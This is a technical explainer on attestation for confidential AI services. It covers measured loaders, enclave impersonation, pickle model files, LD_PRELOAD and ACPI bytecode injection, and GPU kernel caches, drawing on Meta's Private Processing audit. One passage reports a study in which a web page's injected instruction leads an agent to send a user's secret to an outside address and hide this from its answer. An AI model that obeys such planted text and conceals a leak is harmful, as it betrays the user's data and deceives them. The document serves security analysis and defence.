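Unlike the REPORT_DATA field on AMD's processors, the registers still preserve a record of loaded code if the software that made the record is later compromised. Software on an AMD machine can keep its own list of loaded files and put a hash of the list into REPORT_DATA, but it supplies the value again for each report. If a malicious plug-in takes control of the software that requests reports, it can supply the hash of a list that omits the plug-in. On an Intel machine, if the software extended a register before loading the plug-in, the plug-in can't remove that record,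 which remains until the virtual machine restarts. A software version of a TPM, running in a more privileged layer of the virtual machine, can give AMD systems a similar register.

### Refusing files that are not on the list

A measured loader is a program that checks the hashes of further files before loading them, and the launch digest covers the loader itself. Private Processing's package loader works this way. It prevents packages that fail the check from loading, whereas IMA would only record that they had loaded. Before the virtual machine starts, the host computer places each package in a shared folder, together with a manifest and the signed proof that Cloudflare has logged it. The manifest lists the packages' names, versions and expected hashes. During start-up, the loader hashes each package and compares the result with the manifest and the proof. Meta also requires service containers,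 models and their system prompts to be verified before loading.

The launch digest also identifies a package loaded later if the package's expected hash is stored in the root filesystem. If the host supplies the manifest and the loader relies on Cloudflare's signature, the digest identifies only the loader's rule, which is to run any package with a valid log entry in the right category. Meta describes both a manifest in the root filesystem and one from the host.

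Suppose Meta has logged versions 7 and 8 of a container, and version 7 has a flaw that exposes messages. Both versions satisfy the rule, so two virtual machines running them can have the same launch digest. A phone can tell them apart only by the container's own hash, so the attestation agent reports that hash and the phone's policy specifies which log proofs must be present.

With that hash in the evidence, the phone can refuse version 7. Meta publishes a list of revoked files every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours. Log entries also expire, after weeks for the base image and months for models. A virtual machine ordinarily gets the time from the hypervisor, so an operator could try to keep an old version in use by turning back the clock. To prevent this, Meta uses a counter in AMD's processor that the hypervisor cannot influence, and sets it at start-up from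 an authenticated time server.

A loader also has to close the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If it hashes a file in a folder that the host controls and then reads the file again to run it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. The safe order is to copy the file into the virtual machine's protected memory, hash the copy and run that copy. Meta writes that its software validates each file before copying it into the virtual machine's memory. Taken literally, this is the unsafe order, but Meta may be loosely describing a correct procedure.

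### Borrowing an enclave's identity

Checking files against a list gives no protection if an attacker can supply the list. Gregor and colleagues showed this on SCONE and SGX-LKL, two frameworks that run ordinary applications inside SGX enclaves. A cloud operator can read an enclave's image before it is loaded, so customers cannot put secrets in the image. Instead, the frameworks attest the enclave, then send it a configuration that includes the customer's decryption keys.

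In SCONE, the measurement of a Python enclave covers the interpreter but not the Python program. The framework does check that the program's files are in their expected state, but it learns the expected state from the configuration. Any two Python programs that use the same interpreter therefore have the same measurement. An attacker who controls the cloud machine can exploit this in four steps:

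1. The attacker starts the genuine interpreter in an enclave, with a configuration of the attacker's own. It loads a small program, the report server, which asks the processor for attestation reports containing any extra data the attacker chooses.
2. An ordinary program outside the enclave, the impersonator, generates a key pair. It contacts the customer's verifier and asks for the configuration of the customer's application.
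3. The verifier demands evidence. The impersonator gets the report server to produce a report that contains its own public key.
4. The verifier finds a genuine signature, the expected measurement and a key that matches the connection. It sends the customer's secrets to the impersonator.

The attack succeeds even though the report is fresh and no hardware key has leaked. It works because users rely on measured software to put only its own public key in the report, and here the measured software is an interpreter that will run anybody's program. The attack needs little code. For Python on SCONE, the report server took 33 lines of Python and 76 lines of C, and the impersonator took 75 lines. A version for the JavaScript system NodeJS was about as short.

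SGX-LKL had more defences. An enclave accepted a configuration only once, only from the holder of a particular key, and only for a program on an encrypted disk. But the cloud machine supplied that key when it started the enclave, and the measurement didn't cover the key. Gregor and colleagues substituted their own key, configured the enclave as a report server, and then used its reports to deceive the real customer.

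They demonstrated the attack only on these two frameworks. Two others, Gramine and Occlum, also let applications request reports containing data of their choice, but leave secret delivery to each developer. Gregor and colleagues argue by the same reasoning that confidential VMs from AMD and Intel have a similar weakness if they load shared libraries or data from the host, but did not test this.

An earlier system, Haven, proposed including the configuration in the enclave's measured image, but this would expose any secrets in it to the cloud operator. SinClave instead gives each enclave a measurement that is valid only once. When the cloud machine builds the enclave, it adds a page of memory containing the cryptographic identity of the customer's verifier and a random token from that verifier. The measurement covers this page like any other.

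The verifier has to know in advance what the new measurement should be. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes and carries an internal state from one block to the next. The verifier can therefore store the state that the hash reaches after the common part of the enclave, then continue from there with the extra page:

```
S = internal state after hashing the common enclave
expected measurement = finish(S, page containing token and verifier identity)
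```

This takes 32 microseconds, however large the enclave is. Once running, the enclave accepts a configuration only from the verifier named on its page. An attacker who leaves the page unchanged cannot configure the enclave as a report server. If the attacker writes a different verifier's identity on the page, the measurement no longer matches. The attacker cannot reuse a token either, because the verifier accepts each token only once.

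Obtaining the page adds about 26.3 milliseconds to each start. In tests with real applications, SinClave added 1.03% to the running time of a simple Python program, 2.49% to image classification and 13.2% to training a small image model with PyTorch. Gregor and colleagues call these overheads negligible, which is generous for the 13.2% figure. They do not explain why an overhead incurred mostly at start-up should slow a training run so much.

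The remedy also assumes that the customer, who runs the verifier and writes the configuration, is honest. This assumption suits a company that rents a cloud machine for its own program. In a public AI service, however, the operator chooses the configuration and may be the party users distrust. A one-time token from the operator would show only that the operator had configured the enclave. Users need to see what the operator loaded, so Private Processing reports the container's hash.

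### Allowing only code fixed in advance

Apple has taken the strictest approach with Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's June 2024 announcement, a server can run only code on a list signed by Apple and approved for that server. A separate security processor loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The operating system also does not allow the kind of memory that JIT compilation needs, so attackers can't inject new machine code. Administrators have no remote shell for starting other programs.

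Users' devices send requests only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. If Apple's restrictions work, that evidence covers all the machine code that can run until the server restarts. This is much stronger evidence than a launch digest alone, because the verifier doesn't have to find out what code was loaded later. Apple can impose these restrictions because it designs the chips, the operating system and much of the AI software. A company that uses standard GPU software would first have to deal with the code that such software generates while running.

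A ban on new machine code does not by itself cover instructions that an approved program interprets. The interpreter's signed code stays the same whatever script it reads. To cover scripts as well, designers have to leave out general-purpose interpreters or apply the same restrictions to the files that interpreters read.

### Model files that contain code

Loading a model file can run code, even though the model itself is data, consisting of numbers that another program multiplies and adds. Many developers have stored models in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can tell Python to import a function and call it. Whoever prepares the file can make it run an operating-system command before it returns the numbers. The model may then work normally, so its answers would not reveal that the command had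 run.

Checking the file's hash doesn't help if the approved file is malicious. An IMA policy that records only executables would not record the file, because Python opens it as ordinary data.

Pickle files matter particularly in Private Processing because Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs it logs but keeps models and system prompts private, publishing only their hashes. Meta justifies this by stating that the private files include no code, binaries or executables. But a model in pickle format could contain code that outside researchers could not inspect, even if Cloudflare had properly signed the model's hash.

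Hess and colleagues reported the use of pickle files as finding TOB-WAPI-15 in their audit of Private Processing. The remedy is to move to safetensors, a format that has no instructions to execute. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the numbers themselves follow. A specially prepared file could still exploit any flaw in the program that reads it, but the format gives a model's publisher no way to call a function.

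## Which configuration and inputs lie outside the measurement?

Many files that aren't programs, including model files without code, can change what a service does. A settings file can determine which library a program loads. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message, can specify what the model should leave out of its answers. A service reads much of this data after the processor has computed the launch digest.

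Everything a program reads belongs to one of four classes, depending on what the measured software does with it:

| Class | Treatment | Example from Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | A hash of the data goes into the launch digest, or into a register that start-up software extends, before the data has any effect | The command line of the operating-system kernel |
| Hash-checked | Measured code compares the data with a hash fixed in the measured image, and stops if they differ | The root filesystem |
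| Validated | Measured code accepts varying data but treats it as possibly hostile, and limits its form or its effects | Settings from the host computer, since a repair in 2025 |
| Unchecked | Measured code uses the data as it arrives | The same settings before the repair |

Suppose P is a program, c is the data that the measurement fixes, directly or through a hash check, and x is everything else the program reads. The service's behaviour is P(c, x), but a matching hash identifies only P and c. To conclude that the service protects messages, a reviewer has to show that P(c, x) protects them for every x the program accepts. This is feasible if the program validates x and accepts only, say, a network address and a few numbers. If the program uses x unchecked, one machine can protect messages while another with the same hash exposes them.

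In its account of the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Data can safely go unmeasured if another party checks it. For example, a Private Processing machine gets its AMD certificates from the untrusted host, but the phone verifies their signatures itself, so a false certificate would only make the connection fail.

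One small setting can disable disk encryption. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes the header at the start of a disk encrypted with LUKS2, the usual Linux format. The header specifies which cipher protects the data, and a cloud operator who stores the disk can rewrite the header. If the confidential VM accepts any cipher named there, including a "null" cipher that leaves data unchanged, it will write its secrets to the operator's disk unencrypted, even though the encryption program is the approved one and works as its programmers intended.

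Some settings, such as AMD's launch policy, appear in the attestation report but not in the launch digest. Two virtual machines with the same digest can have different policies, so a verifier has to check the policy separately. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp app did not enforce all the protections available in the policy (TOB-WAPI-9). Meta now enforces the recommended settings for debugging and migration, but its virtualisation software does not yet support some of the other recommended settings.

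### A settings file that loaded foreign code

Each Private Processing machine needs its own data, such as its network address, clock settings and certificates. At the time of the audit, the host computer supplied this data on a virtual disk, which the confidential VM neither measured nor validated. During start-up, a script copied specific files from the disk into the VM's filesystem.

One of these files set environment variables (named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts) for a small service that set up a connection for monitoring data. On Linux, the environment variable LD_PRELOAD can name a library for the system to load into a program before the program's own libraries. Programmers use it to test or adjust software without rebuilding it.

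Trail of Bits described how an engineer at Meta with access to the host could exploit this (TOB-WAPI-13, high severity):

1. The engineer adds a malicious library to the virtual disk, and a line to the settings file that names the library.
2. The copying script accepts the library, because it looks like one of the log proofs that belong on the disk. The script's list allowed any file in the proofs folder whose name had the right ending.
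3. The processor computes the expected launch digest, since the virtual machine's own image is unaltered.
4. The monitoring service starts with full administrator rights and loads the library, which replaces the main service with a copy that leaks users' data through the logs.
5. Phones connect, check a valid attestation report, and send their messages.

Meta resolved the finding by validating the file, which may now set only certain variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. For the longer term, the auditors advised Meta to stop passing any outside data in environment variables and use configuration files instead. Environment variables are risky because the system acts on some of them, such as LD_PRELOAD, before the program starts, so they can affect a program whose code never mentions them.

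Validation code can also contain mistakes. The copying script wrote file names to a list, one per line, and gave the list to a copying program. Linux permits line breaks in file names, so the copying program would read a name containing one as two names, and the second could be that of a file not on the original list. With Meta's settings, such a file could end up only in the top-level folder, where it did no immediate harm. A small change to the list of permitted files could have let an attacker replace the command shell. The auditors recorded this as an informational finding, TOB-WAPI-14. Meta resolved it by separating the names with the null character, which no file name can contain, and by listing every permitted file in full.

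### Hardware descriptions that contain programs

Most computers describe their hardware to the operating system in tables that follow a standard called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). A virtual machine has whatever hardware the hypervisor simulates or passes through, so the hypervisor writes the tables. In Private Processing, the hypervisor sent them to the virtual machine through a virtual device during start-up. They were not in the initial memory, so the launch digest did not cover them.

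Some ACPI tables contain bytecode in a language called AML, which the operating-system kernel interprets. Software often controls a device by writing to particular memory addresses, so AML programs can read and write memory by address. A hostile hypervisor can therefore describe a device that doesn't exist and give it an initialisation routine. The kernel runs the routine during start-up, and the routine can overwrite any part of the virtual machine's memory. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the interpreter is part of the virtual machine's own kernel and the processor decrypts memory for it as for any other software in the virtual machine.

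Trail of Bits confirmed this on Meta's virtual machines with a table that wrote a recognisable number to a chosen address (TOB-WAPI-17, high severity). Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues had presented the technique at Black Hat Europe in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). In their research paper *BadAML* (October 2025), they demonstrated working attacks on Linux and Windows and argued that the method does not depend on the operating system or the make of processor.

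The Linux demonstration altered a script in the in-memory copy of the initial RAM disk after the processor had measured it. The altered script opened a command prompt with full rights. Meyer (2026) notes some limits of this test in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*. The researchers did not control the commercial cloud hosts they used, so they loaded the malicious table from inside the virtual machine. They also relied on memory addresses read from its logs.

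Meyer works on Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs packaged applications in confidential VMs, and could test the whole path from a host. The attack changed four bytes of private memory. Meyer had made the target easy to find by planting a 16-megabyte file with a repeating pattern and turning off compression of the RAM disk. An attacker on a real system would have to find the right address without this help. The test still confirms, as the WhatsApp audit had, that a host can write to memory that the hardware is supposed to keep from it.

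There are several defences, and they put the tables in different classes:

- Turning ACPI off removes the danger, but according to Meyer the virtual machine then fails to recognise additional processors and many devices, and cannot rely on ACPI to shut down.
- Meta's repair makes the tables hash-checked. A new bootloader, which the launch digest covers, contains the expected digest of the tables and compares it with what the hypervisor supplies. The auditors recommended that Meta also publish the tables, so that outsiders can see what the digest stands for.
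- On Intel's TDX, start-up firmware can measure the tables into a runtime register. Contrast's security advisory *GHSA g9ww x58f 9g6m* (March 2026) therefore lists its AMD platforms as affected and its Intel platform as unaffected. Malicious bytecode could still run on the Intel platform, but a verifier that checks the register would see an unexpected value.
- A sandbox leaves the tables unmeasured and restricts what their bytecode can do. Takekoshi and colleagues changed the interpreter so that AML can access only unencrypted memory, which a virtual machine uses to communicate with devices.

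Takekoshi and colleagues tested their sandbox on 18 configurations of confidential VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, covering both operating systems and both makes of processor. It stopped the attacks, and the legitimate AML programs kept working because they used only unencrypted memory. The sandbox made each AML memory access 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but AML makes few accesses, mostly during start-up. Contrast has adopted a similar sandbox, and Privasys' patch *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory* (2026) proposed one for Linux in general.

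Meyer rejected reference values for Contrast because the tables vary with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the devices. A verifier would need a separate value for every variation, and somebody would have to audit each one. Meta runs its own hosts and can presumably keep to a few hardware configurations, so a fixed digest is practical there. A cloud that lets customers choose their machines has more reason to use a sandbox.

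### Two directories with the same digest

Even data that the software does check against a hash can change if the hash leaves something out. Private Processing treats a model or a set of prompts as a directory of files, and Meta publishes one digest for each directory. To compute it, the software hashed the contents of each file, put the hashes in the alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result:

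```
digest = H(H(contents of file 1) || H(contents of file 2) || ...)
```

The names determine the order but are not part of the data that goes into the hash. Trail of Bits gave an example with two files of prompts, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones (TOB-WAPI-19):

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Directory A | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, containing LONG PROMPT | `summarize_short_conversations.json`, containing SHORT PROMPT |
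| Directory B | `ignored.json`, containing LONG PROMPT | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, containing SHORT PROMPT |

Both directories have the digest H(H(LONG PROMPT) || H(SHORT PROMPT)). A service that loads directory B will use the prompt for short conversations on long ones, and the check will succeed. AMD's launch digest avoids this kind of mistake because the record for each page of memory includes the page's address. Here, the software could hash each name along with the contents:

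```
digest = H(H(name 1) || H(contents 1) || H(name 2) || H(contents 2) || ...)
```

The auditors suggested packing the directory into a single archive file, which preserves the names, and hashing the archive. They also wanted the digest to include the purpose of the files, so that nobody could take a package approved for one purpose and use it for another.

The auditors rated the finding as low severity because an attacker can't introduce new contents by renaming files, and the new names have to keep the files in the same order. In their scenario, a Meta engineer includes an apparently unused file that reviewers ignore, and later renames it so the service loads it as a model. The file could then have taken over the machine through pickle, which Meta has since stopped using.

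The finding was still unresolved when the audit ended, although the audit report's executive summary lists it as resolved. Meta replied that the private files neither contain unmeasured code nor allow it to run, and that its internal rules on code review and access make the attack less feasible. The first point addresses the auditors' scenario but not their example with the prompts, in which the service behaves differently without running any unmeasured code. The second requires users to trust Meta to control its staff, but the system is supposed to protect users from that staff.

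A related mistake made the check ineffective. If a model or prompt failed verification, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway (TOB-WAPI-23). Meta fixed this before launch. A hash check is useful only if a failed check prevents the measured software from continuing.

### Settings that change a model's answers

AI services have an unusual amount of configuration that affects their output. A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and many people think of them as the model. But the same weights can give very different answers, depending on several other files and settings:

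| Component | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a number | If somebody swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the service prints the opposite of the model's answer |
| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt and the messages into a single text for the model, marking who wrote what | Insert an instruction into every conversation, or only into those that contain a chosen word |
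| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Make the model promote a product or omit a subject |
| Sampling settings | Determine how the software picks each token from the model's scores | Make unlikely answers common, or cut answers short |
| Safety-filter threshold | Sets the score at which a filter blocks a request or an answer | Turn the filter off in practice, although it still runs |

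The chat template is easy to overlook because it usually comes in a small file with the tokenizer. It is a short program in a templating language and can contain conditions. Users normally see neither the template nor the text it produces.

Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, shows how much one number can matter. The model gives every possible next token i a score z(i), and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

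```
p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum over all j of exp(z(j) / T)
```

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the first token 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. An operator can therefore make a model less reliable without touching its weights.

In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate that input text can make an unchanged model disclose a secret. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in a confidential VM as an agent that could fetch web pages. Its system prompt stated that tool results were untrusted data, not instructions. A user gave the agent a secret reference number, asked it not to send the number to external services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The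 café's page contained an instruction to open another web address with the secret in it and not to mention this. The agent did so, and its answer gave only the opening hours.

The researchers then gave the saved conversation to a second agent that used the same model. This agent's system prompt instructed it to investigate the conversation and treat saved messages as evidence. It read the same malicious instruction, did not follow it, and correctly reported that the instruction had come from the web page. Both agents ran at a temperature of 0, so random sampling does not explain the difference. This was a single trial, and the agents also had different tasks and tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of the system prompt or show how often such attacks succeed. But the weights were identical, so a user could not have predicted the difference in behaviour from a hash of them.

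### Adding the settings to the evidence

Shiina and colleagues built their agent into a system, CORDE, whose attestation covers much of this configuration. The evidence includes the virtual machine's image and, for each container, the image's hash, the start-up command and the mounts (folders attached to the container). If the evidence left out the command, an operator could start an approved program with different options undetected. The container image also contains the expected hashes of the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration. The machine downloads these files separately, and a loader checks them before the program that runs the model can start.

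This hash check covers the model's files, including the chat template if it is in one of them. But a user can be sure of settings that accompany each request, such as the temperature, only if the measured program fixes them or limits their range.

On Intel's processors, a service can instead record its configuration in a runtime register. *dstack audit* describes a system that hashes a file defining all the containers and extends a register with the result. The system does this before the virtual machine creates or receives the keys for its stored data and connections, so any configuration must be recorded before it can use the keys.

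Configuration can also be secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants knew the scoring rules, they could write for the model instead of describing good research. Bicakci proposes that the TEE measure the rules and the prompt template along with the model, and that the agency publish the approved hashes in advance. An auditor could then confirm that the agency used the declared rules without revealing them to applicants. The proposal includes no working system. Bicakci also notes that if the rules are flawed, attestation proves only that the agency applied them consistently.

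### Why a measurement cannot cover everything

A broad measurement changes whenever anything it covers changes, even harmlessly. Suppose a service has four current versions of its container, three models, five system prompts and two chat templates. If one hash covers everything, a verifier may have to accept 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 values. Correcting a spelling mistake in one prompt replaces 24 of them. Few people would examine 120 configurations, and a match with any one of them gives the user less information than a match with a single accepted value.

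If each component has its own hash, the verifier needs only 14 values. But the operator can combine the components in 120 ways, including combinations that nobody has tested, such as an old template that places a new system prompt where it has little effect on the model's output. The verifier can require particular combinations, but it then needs a longer list.

Requests cannot have reference values because nobody knows them in advance. Validation doesn't help much with ordinary language either. Meta could restrict an environment variable to a few kinds of characters, but a service that summarises messages has to accept almost any text, and no known filter reliably recognises text that will steer a model. Bicakci's design removes hidden text from applications and flags phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, but Bicakci acknowledges that the list of phrases can never be complete.

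A service can still record what it received. In Bicakci's design, the TEE signs a record for each application, with hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output. An applicant who appeals can have an auditor use these hashes, which nobody compares with a published list, to check that the model received the right document. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the auditor has to repeat it on the original file to make sure that it removed only what it was supposed to.

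CORDE requires the agent to log data before sending it. Before anything derived from a user's data goes to an outside service or the provider, the agent must submit the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a separate TEE and wait for confirmation. In the café demonstration, the user could find the secret in the record of the second web request. The ledger cannot prevent such a leak, but users who check it can find the leak afterwards.

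Two ledgers running identical software would both have the expected measurement, so a provider could have the agent write to one and show users the other. Shiina and colleagues therefore have each ledger generate its own key pair when it first starts and use the public key as its identity. Users check that the agent's service is connected to the ledger with that key, and later that their records carry signatures that trace back to it. The key cannot be part of the software's published hash because it does not exist until the ledger runs, so the measured software reports it separately over the attested connection.

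Recording every disclosure adds little delay. On 723 test tasks that involved many calls to outside services, CORDE increased the average time per task by 0.44%, and all 13,402 requests that the services received matched a record in the ledger. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid any misuse that would leave evidence for users to find, including hiding data in an encoding that users would not recognise. This assumption is the weaker part of the design, because a provider that believes few users read their records has less reason to avoid such misuse.

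## What does attestation say about the code that runs on the GPU?

Hashes can identify a service's weights, prompts and settings without identifying the programs that do the arithmetic. A language model does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, in small programs called GPU kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might turn scores into probabilities. Software in the confidential VM sends these kernels to the GPU and often generates them while the service is running.

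The GPU's attestation report does not identify the programs that a workload runs on the GPU. Gu and colleagues examined an NVIDIA H100's report and found 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the GPU's driver and VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier, a program in the confidential VM, uses these versions to fetch reference files from NVIDIA. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on the files and compares each record with the values the files allow. It also checks the GPU's certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

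In Private Processing, the host computer passes NVIDIA's reference values to the virtual machine during start-up. Meta says the checking program also contains a fixed list of the VBIOS versions used in its data centres. Without this list, a hostile host could install outdated firmware and supply the genuine reference values for it.

These checks take place before the service runs any GPU kernel. If they succeed, software in the virtual machine can set the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. CENSUS, a security firm, tested H100s on Google's cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). In that test, the virtual machine had to set the ready state after every restart, and the attestation report did not show whether it had done so. The report also does not identify the work the GPU then runs. A GPU running a language model and another mining cryptocurrency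 will have the same measurement records if their firmware and configuration match.

The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, but it runs GPU kernels from any software that has the keys for the encrypted connection. The driver in the confidential VM negotiates those keys, so evidence about the kernels has to come through the VM. We therefore need to examine how the VM obtains the kernels it sends.

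### From source code to the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs execute machine code called SASS, which can differ from one generation of chips to the next. Compilers usually produce PTX first, an intermediate language that stays the same across generations. Many developers of AI software write neither. They use Triton, a language that looks like Python and has its own compiler, or PyTorch, a library for building and running models. A GPU kernel written in Triton goes through five steps on an NVIDIA machine:

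| Step | What happens | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A programmer, or PyTorch's compiler, writes a function in Triton's language | The model and the version of the service |
| Intermediate code | Triton adapts the function to its arguments and translates it into PTX | Argument types, settings, the version of Triton |
| Machine code | NVIDIA's software translates the PTX into SASS | The GPU model and the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform |
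| Copying | The CUDA driver encrypts the SASS, and the GPU decrypts it in its protected memory | Any software that controls the process using the GPU |
| Launch | The driver gives the GPU the code's address, its arguments and the number of threads | The same software |

The first three steps happen on the CPU, inside the confidential VM. The CUDA driver's source code is not public, so Gu and colleagues could not follow the copying directly. They saw the driver obtain the encryption keys and inferred the rest.

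Just-in-time compilation can happen at several points in this sequence. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary CUDA program carries its GPU kernels in a container inside its own file. The developer can translate them into SASS beforehand or leave the translation from PTX until launch. Translation at launch allows an old program to run on a new GPU, using machine code that its publisher has never seen. Triton instead compiles a function from source the first time the service needs it for a particular kind of input.

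PyTorch's compiler reads the operations that make up a model, combines some of them and generates Triton source code for the result. That code need not exist in any file until the service runs.

PyTorch can also generate several versions of an operation, which might divide a matrix differently among the GPU's threads. It runs each version, times it and keeps the fastest, a process called autotuning. According to its source code, PyTorch 2.6 first looks for saved timings in a file on the machine, and if any candidate's timing is missing, it measures them all again. Timings vary a little with temperature and other work, so two identical machines may choose different GPU kernels. These kernels may add the same numbers in a different order, and the different rounding can slightly change the model's scores.

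A verifier could not realistically keep reference values for the final machine code, because it would need one for every combination of GPU model, software version, input size and autotuning choice. A new model would make the list out of date.

### What a measured compiler establishes

A service that compiles its own GPU kernels can still provide indirect evidence about them, because a compiler's output depends on its inputs:

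```
GPU kernel = compile(source, GPU model, tensor shapes, settings, timings)
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its size in each dimension. Suppose the measurement covers the compiler, the service's software and the model, which together determine any generated source code. Suppose also that measured code fixes the settings and that the GPU's certificates identify the GPU model. Tensor shapes still depend partly on the length of users' requests, and timings depend on the machine, but both only affect which GPU kernels the measured compiler produces from the measured source. A reviewer who is satisfied that the compiler works for every shape and timing does not need a hash of each compiled kernel.

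This argument is sound, but it leaves the reviewer with a lot of code to check. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) puts the compiler and related tools for one AMD GPU at two million lines. The argument also requires that no unmeasured setting redirect the compiler and that nothing replace its output.

Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) explains that environment variables control how Triton compiles, runs and stores GPU kernels. One of them, TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER, names a Python module that Triton uses to find compiled files. Like LD_PRELOAD in the WhatsApp audit, this variable can bring unmeasured code into a measured program, so the measured image has to set such variables itself or reject the host's values.

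An attacker who takes over the process that uses the GPU can bypass the compiler and send the GPU their own machine code. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the VM also defeats the GPU's protection. Before a GPU kernel is copied to the GPU, it is ordinary data in the process's memory, and according to Lindenmeier and colleagues the CUDA runtime does not check that it is sending the intended kernel. Even an attacker who can only write to that memory could therefore alter a GPU kernel, or substitute another legitimate one, without changing any program that runs on the CPU.

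### Compiled files from another machine

The more common difficulty is that services avoid compiling whenever they can. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) reports a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on a computer with two AMD GPUs. The model took 112 seconds to start when the software compiled its GPU kernels, and just over 62 seconds when it loaded them from a cache of compiled files. An operator that starts new machines whenever demand rises has good reason to compile once and distribute the cache.

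If the kernel cache comes from elsewhere, the GPU runs machine code of unknown origin instead of the measured compiler's output. The launch digest still covers the compiler, but that compiler did not produce the kernels that run.

The hashes in a cache can give a false impression of protection. PyTorch finds a compiled model by a hash of the compiler's inputs, including the operations and the tensors' shapes. This hash does not depend on the compiled code, so an attacker can replace the code without changing the hash. Other files in PyTorch's cache have names derived from their contents, but if a file with the expected name already exists, the function that saves new files leaves it in place without checking its contents.

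The saved autotuning results are less dangerous. An attacker who alters that file can make PyTorch choose a slow GPU kernel, or one that rounds differently, but PyTorch will still choose among versions its own compiler generated.

Triton's cache has the same weakness. Red Hat's engineers write that Triton loads a cached GPU kernel after "a simple signature + arguments match without any additional checks". Here "signature" means a description of a function and its arguments, not a cryptographic signature. The engineers consider it unclear whether an attacker could fully exploit this, but see ample room for corrupted results and crashes. They mainly consider operators that want to protect their own services. In a confidential VM, the operator may be the attacker, and a GPU kernel it altered would work directly on users' decrypted data.

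Red Hat's remedy is to sign the compiled files with a cryptographic key:

1. The operator runs the service on a small scale, and Triton compiles the GPU kernels it needs.
2. After testing them, the operator copies the chosen cache entries to a new directory and signs every file with a private key.
3. Each production machine receives the signed directory, the public key and a replacement for Triton's cache manager.
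4. When Triton looks up a GPU kernel, the new manager checks the signatures before returning the names of the files. If a signature is wrong, it raises an error, which usually stops the program.

In a demonstration, Red Hat's engineers overwrote part of a signed file with random data, and the program stopped with the message "Invalid signature".

The scheme cannot sign GPU kernels when Triton compiles them. Each cache entry lists its files with their full paths, so moving an entry to the signed directory means rewriting the list, which would invalidate an earlier signature. If a GPU kernel is missing from the signed directory, the operator can let Triton compile it into the ordinary, unsigned cache, or forbid this and have the service fail when it needs that GPU kernel.

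PyTorch and vLLM (a widely used program for running language models) are a bigger problem because they store Triton's compiled files in their own caches and load them with their own code. Red Hat's engineers acknowledge that their manager can therefore act only once, when Triton first runs. Later loads bypass it. Private Processing runs its models with vLLM, so this scheme would give it little protection.

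The way Triton loads files leaves two further gaps. The manager checks the files and returns their names, but separate software, the driver stub, then opens them again. Anyone who can write to the directory could change a file in between. Triton also generates the stub and keeps it in the cache, and Red Hat's example does not sign it, so an altered stub could load a different file from the one the manager approved. Checking the whole cache after copying it into protected memory, as a careful measured loader does, would prevent the host from exploiting either gap.

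If the operator holds the private key, its signature shows that the operator approved the GPU kernels, which doesn't help users who distrust the operator. Red Hat's other proposal comes closer to what those users need. It packages a cache as a container image and signs it with Cosign, a tool that can also record the signature in a public log.

### The logged cache in Private Processing

Meta treats the cache as a separate piece of software. Its October 2026 white paper lists a namespace for the "LLM runtime kernel cache" in Cloudflare's log, separate from the namespaces for the model and the container that runs it. The virtual machine must verify the cache against its log proof before loading it, as it does with models and prompts.

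A user's phone verifies only the orchestrator's virtual machine, so it relies on the measured software there to require a valid proof for the cache.

The log proof does not show that the files were compiled from the source code that reviewers examined. Meta says it does not keep code private, and compiled GPU kernels are code, so eligible researchers should be able to obtain the cache.

Inspecting the GPU machine code would be slow because NVIDIA publishes little about it. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues had to build their own tools to decode and generate it for *SAGE* (2022). A researcher could instead recompile the source and compare the results, but Meta would first have to disclose the exact compiler versions, settings and tensor shapes. It would also have to disclose the autotuning choices, because autotuning selects GPU kernels by timing them, and a new run might select different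 ones.

A service can avoid the question by starting every virtual machine with an empty cache and compiling everything inside the machine. In Red Hat's test, this would have added about 50 seconds to each start. The delay matters little if the machine then runs for days, but it is a serious problem for a service that has to add machines within seconds.

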